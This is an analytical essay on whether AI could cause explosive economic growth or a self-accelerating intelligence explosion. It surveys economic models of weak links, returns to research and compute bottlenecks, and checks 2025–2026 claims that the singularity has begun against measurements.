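He later gave three reasons in IEEE Spectrum why machine workers would speed up growth. Factories can make capable machines far sooner than parents and schools can produce workers, which he thought could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of machine workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing. A faster-growing economy would also use and study computers more, so they would improve faster. His main 1998 calculation, which is conservative, includes the first two reasons but not the third and gives a doubling time of about 18 months. The two-week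 figure comes from his work on growth modes, and the 1998 calculation does not confirm it.

Wages rise while machines do few jobs, because the machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Once machines do most jobs, wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. People could still grow rich if they owned a constant share of the capital.

In the same paper, Hanson defended his result by citing his historical curves. Their median forecast was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. Its actual doubling time in 2025 was about 20 years.

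### One scarce task can hold back the rest

Machines have been replacing labour for two centuries without causing explosive growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones discuss a model by the economist Joseph Zeira that suggests they should have raised growth. In the model, long-run growth in output per person equals the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − a, where a is the share of tasks that machines do. If growth is 2% when machines do a third of the tasks, it should be 13% when they do nine-tenths and 27% when they do 95%. The share of income that goes to owners of capital should rise as well. Instead, US growth and the capital share were both roughly stable for most of the twentieth century.

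Aghion and his co-authors resolve the puzzle with an observation by the economist William Baumol. Farming and manufacturing became much more productive, and their products became so cheap that they account for a shrinking share of spending. More and more of the economy consists of work that is essential but hard to improve, and this work limits total output.

Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If it is 0.5 and all tasks count equally,

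total output = number of tasks / sum of (1 / output of each task).

Suppose an economy has ten tasks, each with an output of 1, and its total output is 10 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the task outputs. The total is then 10 / 10, or 1. If machines make output unlimited on nine of the tasks, nine of the reciprocals fall to zero and one stays at 1. The total rises to 10 / 1, so the economy is only ten times as large even though output is unlimited on 90% of the tasks.

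The example assumes that the people who did the other nine tasks stay idle. If they all join the last one and do it equally well, its output rises tenfold too, and the total becomes 100. The gain also varies enormously with the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if freed workers stay idle | Gain if they all move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
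| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Weak links cap the size of the economy but still allow a short burst of very fast growth. Growing tenfold in nine years means growing about 30% a year, which meets Davidson's definition of explosive growth. Growing a hundredfold takes between six and seven doublings, or about three months for an economy that doubles every two weeks. But machines would have to take over nine-tenths of all work in those three months, which is much harder to believe than the doublings themselves.

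The same mechanism can explain steady growth in the past. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output can grow at a constant rate while capital earns about a third of income. Workers still earn the other two-thirds, even as their share of tasks approaches zero, because the tasks they keep are the scarce ones.

### How long the last links hold

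Jones and Tonetti measured how much automation had contributed to US growth and then projected it forwards. They use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour almost always find values below one, which they treat as an upper limit for substitution between tasks. They also point out that a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown.

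Their formula implies that unlimited productivity in software, which makes up 2% of the US economy, would raise output by at most 2% if the elasticity is 0.5 or less. Unlimited productivity in all work that can be done remotely at a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by 18%. Both figures assume that the displaced workers stay idle. Even if those workers took up the remaining human work and were equally good at it, the gain from unlimited productivity in remote work would be just under 50%.

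To project growth, Jones and Tonetti let the economy pay for research that improves machines, so that automation speeds up. These are their results in the preliminary version of March 2026, for an economy in which the last tasks become automatable only gradually:

| | Machines improve as in US business generally | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain of machines over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
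| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Long run | drifts towards 19% | infinite income just before 2060 |

In the first column, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been with no acceleration. In the second, growth becomes infinite despite the weak links. Such an economy reaches a two-week doubling time 19 days before that point, according to a simplified equation in Jones and Tonetti's appendix. If a few per cent of tasks always need people, growth doesn't explode in either column. It eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti guess is 0.5% a year.

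For their historical measurements, they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over. By this count, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call the measurement heroic. When they halved the rate of automation, the smallest advantage of machines consistent with the data fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The slow scenario is therefore much less certain than its smooth curves make it look, and the numbers have already changed between drafts. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critic quoted one version in which an explosion might be detectable only some time after 2100.

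That critic thinks the two camps disagree mainly about how seriously bottlenecks constrain growth. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The blogger also disagrees with Jones about how severe the constraints will be. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links may make AI dangerous sooner, since someone who breaks a single link, such as the financial system, can do great damage.

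Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. In their model every task is essential to everything else. But a chip factory staffed by machines does not need kindergarten teachers or footballers, though it may well need electricians. The decisive tasks for an explosion are those required to make more machines and do more research. If machines could do all of these, their number could grow explosively even while measured world output rose more slowly, because a large part of spending would go on services that only people provide. The question of which tasks hold up the rest also arises within AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds a self-sustaining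 acceleration in 49% of his simulations.

### Nordhaus looks for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether existing data show an explosion approaching. The answer again depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. One of his simulations, as described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth speeds up even though innovation does not, because the fastest-improving input makes up a growing share of the economy.

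Nordhaus derived six tests of whether a singularity is approaching. Productivity growth should be accelerating, but it had been slowing. Capital's share of income should be rising towards 100%, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Four of the six tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near, which the summary interprets as not before 2100.

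These tests are useful because they could have supported a singularity. They are better at detecting a gradual approach than at ruling out a sudden one, since an economy in which machines could not yet do the crucial tasks would fail them until shortly before the change. Capital's share of income may also be an unreliable sign. In the main version of Jones and Tonetti's model, it settles at about 36% even when growth later explodes, because human work keeps its value until the end. A stable share is therefore evidence against Nordhaus's kind of singularity, in which capital easily substitutes for labour, but not against theirs. In their data for US business, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, which is the direction Nordhaus looked for but still far from 100%.

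### How fast machines would have to copy themselves

Suppose machines could do every task. An economy that doubled every two weeks would still have to double its machines, buildings and power stations at about the same pace, unless each of them became more productive. The investment equation from step 1 shows what this requires. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, a country's capital is worth two and a half years of its output, a fifth of output goes into new capital, and 5% of capital wears out each year. The table gives the time in which capital would have to produce output equal to its own value:

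| Growth of the economy | A fifth of output invested | All output invested |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 8 months | 3.2 years |
| Doubling every two weeks | 4 days | 20 days |

Today's capital takes two and a half years to produce output equal to its own value. It is therefore already productive enough for 30% annual growth, Davidson's threshold, if machines supplied the labour and society reinvested everything. Reinvesting everything is an extreme assumption, but a normal rate of investment would also be enough if capital were about four times as productive. For a two-week doubling, capital would have to be 45 times as productive as it is today even if nobody consumed anything, and more than 200 times as productive with a normal rate of investment.

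These figures share an assumption with Hanson's model, in which society can produce capital instantly and put it to work at once. Real factories take time to build, and during that time the rest of the economy has to keep doubling. If all output goes into new machines and none wear out, a delay between paying for a machine and using it has these effects on a two-week doubling:

| Delay before a new machine starts work | Time in which it must then produce its own value |
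|---|---|
| None | 20 days |
| Two weeks | 10 days |
| Three months | 5 hours |
| One year | 0.03 seconds |

An economy therefore cannot double in two weeks if it depends on equipment that takes even a few months to build. Self-copying at that speed is physically possible, since duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double its mass in a few days. But duckweed makes only more duckweed, from water, air, sunlight and a few dissolved minerals. An industrial economy would need mines, refineries, chip plants and robots that all copied themselves about as fast.

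Energy sets another limit. People use energy at an average rate of about 20 trillion watts, and sunlight reaches Earth at about 174,000 trillion watts, nearly 9,000 times as much. If energy use grew in step with output, it would match all of that sunlight after 13 doublings, or half a year at two weeks each. Even collecting the sun's entire output in space would allow only 44 doublings, or about 20 months of growth. Nuclear fusion could supply energy beyond what sunlight provides, but it would also add heat. After six or seven doublings, or about three months, the waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

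Economic output is measured by value, not weight, so it could grow faster than energy use. If each doubling of output raised energy use by only 41%, the available sunlight could support a year of growth instead of half a year. Growth in things that need little energy, such as software, could in principle continue much longer. But weak links would matter more, because abundant software adds little to an economy that is short of everything else.

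A new era might end before it reached these limits. If it lasted only as many doublings as the farming era did, at two weeks each, it would end after 15 weeks with the economy nearly 200 times as large. If energy use grew at the same rate, it would reach about 2% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Solar panels averaging 40 watts per square metre, day and night, would have to cover almost two-thirds of the world's land to supply that much energy, and the machines would have to install nearly all of them within those 15 weeks.

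## Self-improving AI research: when the feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

AI research needs far less new equipment than a growing economy does, because AI systems could improve their own software on existing chips. This feedback loop accelerates only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the conditions under which such a loop accelerates and estimate roughly whether they hold today. The lead author, the economist Tom Cunningham, works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Authors have used "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a technology that helps to improve itself, as most do, to one that needs no human help at all. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use narrower terms:

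- R&D automatability means that AI can make technical improvements on its own, at least as well as human researchers and at the same cost.
- Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute (the computation that goes into creating a model).
- An intelligence explosion means that AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time.

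Good concluded directly that machines able to design machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. On these definitions, AI could do all the research while its progress kept slowing, or it could help enough to start an acceleration while people still did part of the work.

### A threshold of one

Let Q be all the research that anyone has done on AI software so far, and suppose that the software's efficiency is proportional to Q^r. The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time Q doubles. Suppose also that the software does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then supplies twice as many AI researchers, so

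dQ/dt = c · Q^r,

where c is a constant. Each doubling of Q takes twice as much research as the one before, but the software does research 2^r times as fast. The doubling therefore takes 2 / 2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the last. Counting the length of the first doubling as 1:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 30 | no limit |
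| 1 | equally long | 10 | no limit |
| 1.07 | 0.95 times as long | 8.1 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 2 | half as long | 2.0 | 2 |

If r is 1.2, each doubling is shorter than the last, and infinitely many fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first. If r is 0.7, the doublings keep getting longer and their total time has no limit. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings at an r of 1.2 then make software 4,096 times as efficient in less than six years. At an r of 0.7 the loop fades, but ten doublings still make software 128 times as efficient over thirty years.

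### More loops, more ways to stall

Cunningham and colleagues build their model one feedback at a time. They begin with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model to a given level takes half as much compute. One measure of efficiency is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By that measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Each link in a feedback loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Growth accelerates if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1 and slows down if they add up to less. Suppose that 1% better algorithms directly speed up further improvement by 0.4%. They also raise AI capabilities by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability speeds up improvement by 1%. The loop through capabilities then has a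 strength of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which brings the total to 0.9, so growth slows down. If each 1% of capability sped up improvement by 1.5% instead, the total would be 1.15 and growth would accelerate.

| What the model includes | When algorithmic progress accelerates by itself |
|---|---|
| Human researchers only | The direct effect of past ideas on new ones exceeds 1 |
| AI that helps with research | The direct effect plus the loop through AI capabilities exceeds 1 |
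| Possible shortages of people, chips or data | The same sum exceeds 1, but shortages can reduce it over time |
| AI that improves only some algorithms | The loop exceeds 1 after allowing for the shrinking importance of those algorithms |
| AI income that pays for more chips and data | The research loop and the economic loops together exceed 1 |

In agriculture, chipmaking and other established industries, the direct effect is well below 1. Any acceleration would have to come from the other loops.

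AI is likely to help more with some parts of its own development than with others. This could cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress looks explosive for a while and then stops. If training needs two processes that use equal resources and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. A similar limit applies to code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity.

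The acceleration could also stay within AI research. The loop requires only the "narrow" abilities that help improve algorithms, and these may be easiest to improve where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Broader abilities might lack suitable training data. AI could then produce many mathematical results and better code while work that is harder to judge changed slowly. This weak-link problem resembles the one in the wider economy, but it would limit the effects of the acceleration rather than the acceleration itself.

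In an economic loop, more capable AI earns more or attracts more investment, and the money buys chips and data to improve it further. If adding chips improves capability enough, this loop could sustain an acceleration without any progress in algorithms. But it is slower than a software loop and easier to block. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

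### Today's loop: 9% where 15% is needed

Cunningham and colleagues test the condition by multiplying three numbers: the returns to research, how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities, and how strongly capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency. Progress in AI accelerates if the product is above 1.

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark scores. Judging by past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. They set the returns to research, r, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. At that value, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

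Almost nothing is known about how much research effort rises with each point, so the estimate relies on surveys. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, but meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

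In the simple model above, a loop of this strength behaves like one with an r of about 0.56, so each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. Today's AI therefore speeds up research, but not by enough to keep progress accelerating if human labour and computing power stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, partly because doing tasks faster is not the same as producing more research. A lower figure would make the present loop even weaker. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the effect has been growing. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

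The threshold is no more certain than the estimate of today's loop. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, and the calculation gives quite different results with each of them:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues' choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
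| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. That estimate covers all the software used to make a model, while the 2.5-fold and threefold estimates cover only the first stage of training. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold recently, because AI companies have devoted more computing power to running their own coding models, which would raise the threshold again. It is a reasonable best guess that the loop is too weak, but changing one of these estimates is enough to reverse that conclusion.

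### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If inputs and efficiency both triple every year, r is 1. If inputs triple but efficiency grows ninefold, r is 2. The method works only if both growth rates have been fairly steady.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used it to argue that software progress alone could plausibly accelerate after AI had taken over AI research. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then modelled how fast and how far it might go. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made further estimates for Epoch, while Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier looked at computer chess. Tadepalli lists the results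 alongside his own:

| Estimate | Basis | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of AI | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

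Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both rely heavily on the same 2024 study, so the estimates are not independent. Several results also come from chess or computer vision, and nobody knows whether research on today's language models has similar returns.

Ho and Whitfill are wary of such numbers. Counting the papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting a company's staff and chips misses the academic work it built on. These omissions could bias r in either direction. If outside research grew more slowly than the company's own, the company's figures overstate the growth in total input and the true r is higher than estimated, while faster outside growth means the true r is lower.

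Another problem is that researchers have had more chips to work with every year. In an earlier estimate, Davidson lowered his median for r to about 3 to account for the experiments these chips made possible. He then argued for lowering it further, because each larger generation of hardware also let researchers find algorithms that work only at the new scale, some of which were easy to find. If the hardware stopped growing, so would this supply of easy discoveries.

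### Can better researchers replace experiments?

Calculations with a fixed number of chips usually assume that a shortage of researchers limits AI research. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so even a million brilliant researchers might accomplish little if they all had to wait for the same chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models.

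Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* expresses this objection with the same kind of formula that Hanson used to blend growth modes. With equal weights on computing power K and researchers L, it is

research output = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is below zero, neither input can fully replace the other. If L becomes unlimited while K stays at 1, the L term disappears and output rises to (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ at −0.2, that is 2^5, or 32. An unlimited number of AI researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold at most. The limit changes rapidly with ρ:

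| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2-fold |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4-fold |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32-fold |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | about 1,000-fold |
| 0 or more | 1 or more | no limit |

A 30-fold limit on the speed-up would still allow very fast progress. If algorithmic efficiency now triples every year, it would double about every eight days at 30 times the pace. That is faster than Hanson's two-week doubling, but it is a doubling of software efficiency, not of the world economy.

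Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can support twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. The limit in the table then no longer applies, because it assumes a fixed supply of experiments.

This reply depends on how large the experiments need to be. Davidson raises the possibility that the most important ones use about as much computing power as training a leading model. In that case, if researchers use more efficient algorithms to train better models on the same chips, testing the newest methods takes as much computing power as before, and they can't run more of the important experiments. If they can learn just as much from small models, more efficient algorithms let them run more of these experiments on the same chips.

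The evidence supports neither side strongly. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies substitute researchers for computing power when relative prices change. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Epoch has also said it knows of no good estimate of this parameter. Borrowing one from another industry is risky, because changing the parameter from −0.1 to −0.5 reduces the largest speed-up from a thousandfold to fourfold.

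Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would progress with a million AI researchers, each better than the best human one. No historical record covers such a case, which is a reason to run experiments. A company could randomly give some research teams more people and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. But their answers would be opinions about changes much smaller than those in a software explosion.

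A shortage of computing power for training could be just as serious. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. The 6,930-fold gain in efficiency they accounted for between 2012 and 2023 combined a 2,700-fold gain from changes whose benefit depended on the amount of computing power with a 2.6-fold gain from changes whose benefit did not. If future discoveries are similar and the number of chips stays fixed, AI researchers could find excellent algorithms that no one has enough computing power to use.

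One plausible reply is that companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed number of chips, they would look for different methods. The historical data show that much past progress depended on growing hardware, but not how much progress was possible without it.

### Efficient researchers and capable ones

Most models of a software explosion treat many weak researchers as equivalent to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates improvements in AI's efficiency from improvements in its capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research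 tasks it can perform at all.

For the feedback loop to accelerate, AI's efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little computing power for its own tasks, but the tasks left to humans slow everything else down. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the fixed supply of chips is split among them, so each task gets less computing power.

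Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, even unlimited computing power raises research output by at most about 370-fold. When AI can do 95%, which halves the share left to humans, the limit is roughly six times higher, at about 2,200-fold.

He estimates efficiency mainly from how much less computing power language models need each year to reach the same score on difficult science questions. Combining this with evidence from training, he gets a gain of 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives returns of 1.07.

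For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that an AI system completes half the time. Short tasks are far more common than long ones in METR's collection, and from this distribution he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work it could not do before. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to software rather than more computing power, and calculates capability returns of 3.45.

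Both central estimates are above the threshold of 1, but efficiency is only just above it. When he varied the inputs within the published ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%. He cautions that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

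His main finding is therefore that efficiency progress is the most useful input to measure. Knowing its true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. A government that wanted to prevent an explosion would also do better to target efficiency, because in this model slow efficiency progress prevents one however capable AI becomes. At his central estimate, reducing the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough.

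The model makes an explosion look too easy because it leaves out experiments, which could be the most important bottleneck. Two other simplifications may make an explosion look too hard. The model assumes that people always keep some research tasks, so it can't describe what happens after full automation. It also treats an AI system with better judgement than any human researcher as only a more efficient researcher, although better judgement might change which discoveries researchers make.

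### Explosions that stay finite

Delays can remove the infinity from these models, as they do from Roodman's growth equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the generation time, which is the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once, determines what kind of explosion is possible.

If every generation takes three months, there are only four a year, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity, however large each one is. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if it keeps growing without limit and the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. The gain from each generation can stay the same, as long as the generations shorten quickly enough.

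If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. But if no generation can take less than a month, the process reaches that limit after about 17 generations, or about four years and two months. If each generation improves capability by a constant percentage, capability then grows exponentially, which is very fast but never becomes infinite at a finite date.

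Ord thinks a lower limit of this kind is likely. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the instructions that guide its own work, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly unless the underlying model also changes. Designing better training methods takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. In his model, progress normally accelerates without reaching infinity, a result that the usual equations give only in a rare special case.

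An explosion might then have four phases. AI capability first grows exponentially at a rate set by human research. Its growth accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, then becomes exponential again at a rate set by machines. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some limit. The first three phases resemble one of Hanson's transitions between growth modes, but in AI capability rather than world output.

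In the simple model with r at 1.2, the delay might matter less than the final limit. If the first doubling took a year, doublings would not shrink to a month until software was about three million times as efficient. Nobody knows whether such a large gain is possible. Davidson and Houlden therefore treat the distance to the limits of software and the initial boost from automating research as separate questions from r. A high r would produce a short burst if there were little room for improvement, while a lower r with a lot of room could lead much further.

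Ord also warns against inferring too much from a few measurements. Monthly growth that rises from 10% to 20% to 30% is accelerating, but it need not lead to infinity. An elasticity above 1 over some period is evidence of a coming explosion, but it doesn't prove one, because later improvements might be harder or generations might stop getting shorter. An elasticity below 1 doesn't rule one out.

A measure of AI progress can reach infinity without the system becoming infinitely intelligent. An AI system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality. Similarly, some models assume that AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". He regards these models as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

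Even a finite acceleration could still be dangerous. If AI made its own development ten times faster and kept it at that speed, the world would have to adjust every year to a decade of AI progress at the earlier pace.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the argument from AI research to science and technology in general. They think that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. On that timeline, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

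They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking AI systems do grows more than 500 times as fast. That implies growth of up to about 25-fold a year. Once AI contributes as much as human researchers, its contribution should quickly become much larger, and total research effort should surge.

The growth comes from several sources. By their estimates, the computing power behind the largest training runs has risen about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have made the same computing power go three times as far each year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after the main training add another threefold gain. This projection includes continued growth in hardware, which a software explosion on fixed chips would not have.

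AI could do a century's worth of research in a decade even if its research effort grew much more slowly than 25-fold a year. If human research effort grew by 5% a year for a century, the total would be about 2,600 times this year's effort. Suppose AI matched all human researchers at the start of a decade and progress depended only on the total amount of research. AI effort would then have to grow about 2.25-fold a year to match the century's total in those ten years.

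The weaker assumption is that more thinking can replace time, equipment and experiments. Clinical trials would still take years, and the bottleneck that might limit AI research also applies to most laboratory sciences. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, and expect it to accelerate most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can do much of the work by reasoning or simulation. They expect less acceleration in particle physics and drug development. Their claim is therefore more convincing for fields that rely on reasoning or simulation than for technology as a whole.

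They also assume that AI systems will reach human level at research and that their numbers will keep growing rapidly afterwards. The argument requires companies to keep finding the money and electricity for more chips. Since those chips could supply much of the growth, r does not have to be above 1.

Even this acceleration would be far short of Hanson's two-week doubling. At 3% growth a year, the world economy doubles a little over four times in a century. If output kept pace with technology and grew that much in ten years, it would double about every two years and four months.

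## The claim that the singularity has begun, checked against measurements

Most predictions of a singularity place it years or decades ahead. In 2025 and 2026, several technology executives said it had already begun, a claim that anyone can check against existing data.

### Who has said it, and what each meant

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that AI had passed the "event horizon" and that "the takeoff has commenced". In July 2026 he said "we are now in the singularity", but called it part of "one crazy exponential" without a decisive tipping point. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, also said that month that the singularity had arrived. In August, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated its start to 1 January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, was more guarded, saying humanity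 was "in the foothills of the singularity".

In a lecture at the IMF's annual meetings in October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that the year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He described a loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these support better AI. He expected science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years", so by his account the main effects were still to come.

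None of them claimed that anything was about to become infinite. Altman's "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole, resembles Vinge's image and suggests a limit on prediction. His later "exponential" fits none of the four meanings, because a single exponential never jumps or reaches infinity. The Collisons' exact date suggests a switch between eras, which is Hanson's sense of the word. Clark's loop is an intelligence explosion in the broad sense, and Musk's claim is too vague to match to any one meaning.

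A limit on prediction is hard to test for. Clark evidently did not think he had reached one, since his lecture included an estimate of American output in 2030. A jump in growth or an intelligence explosion is easier to check.

### What an explosion would look like in the data

An explosion driven by AI research should appear first inside AI companies, then in tests of their models, and only later in economic statistics.

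| Measure | Who produces it | Sign of an explosion | How early it would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that AI leads | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | The share nears 100% and research speeds up | First, but the share can also rise without an explosion |
| Score on a capability index | Epoch AI, and Anthropic for its own models | Yearly gains keep growing by more than extra staff and chips explain | After about a year of new models |
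| Length of task that AI can complete | METR | Each doubling takes less time than the last | After several doublings, if the tests are hard enough |
| Gross world product | Statistical offices and the IMF | Growth rises far above 3% a year | Last |

Exponential progress in algorithmic efficiency appears as a straight line on a capability index like Epoch's, because each doubling adds about the same number of points. A steep line therefore suggests an explosion only if it also bends upwards.

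### Research inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The rise is steep, but it doesn't measure how much faster research went. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

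In an article that month, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report, said AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its speed.

METR then published a higher estimate, reporting on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. The main evidence, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

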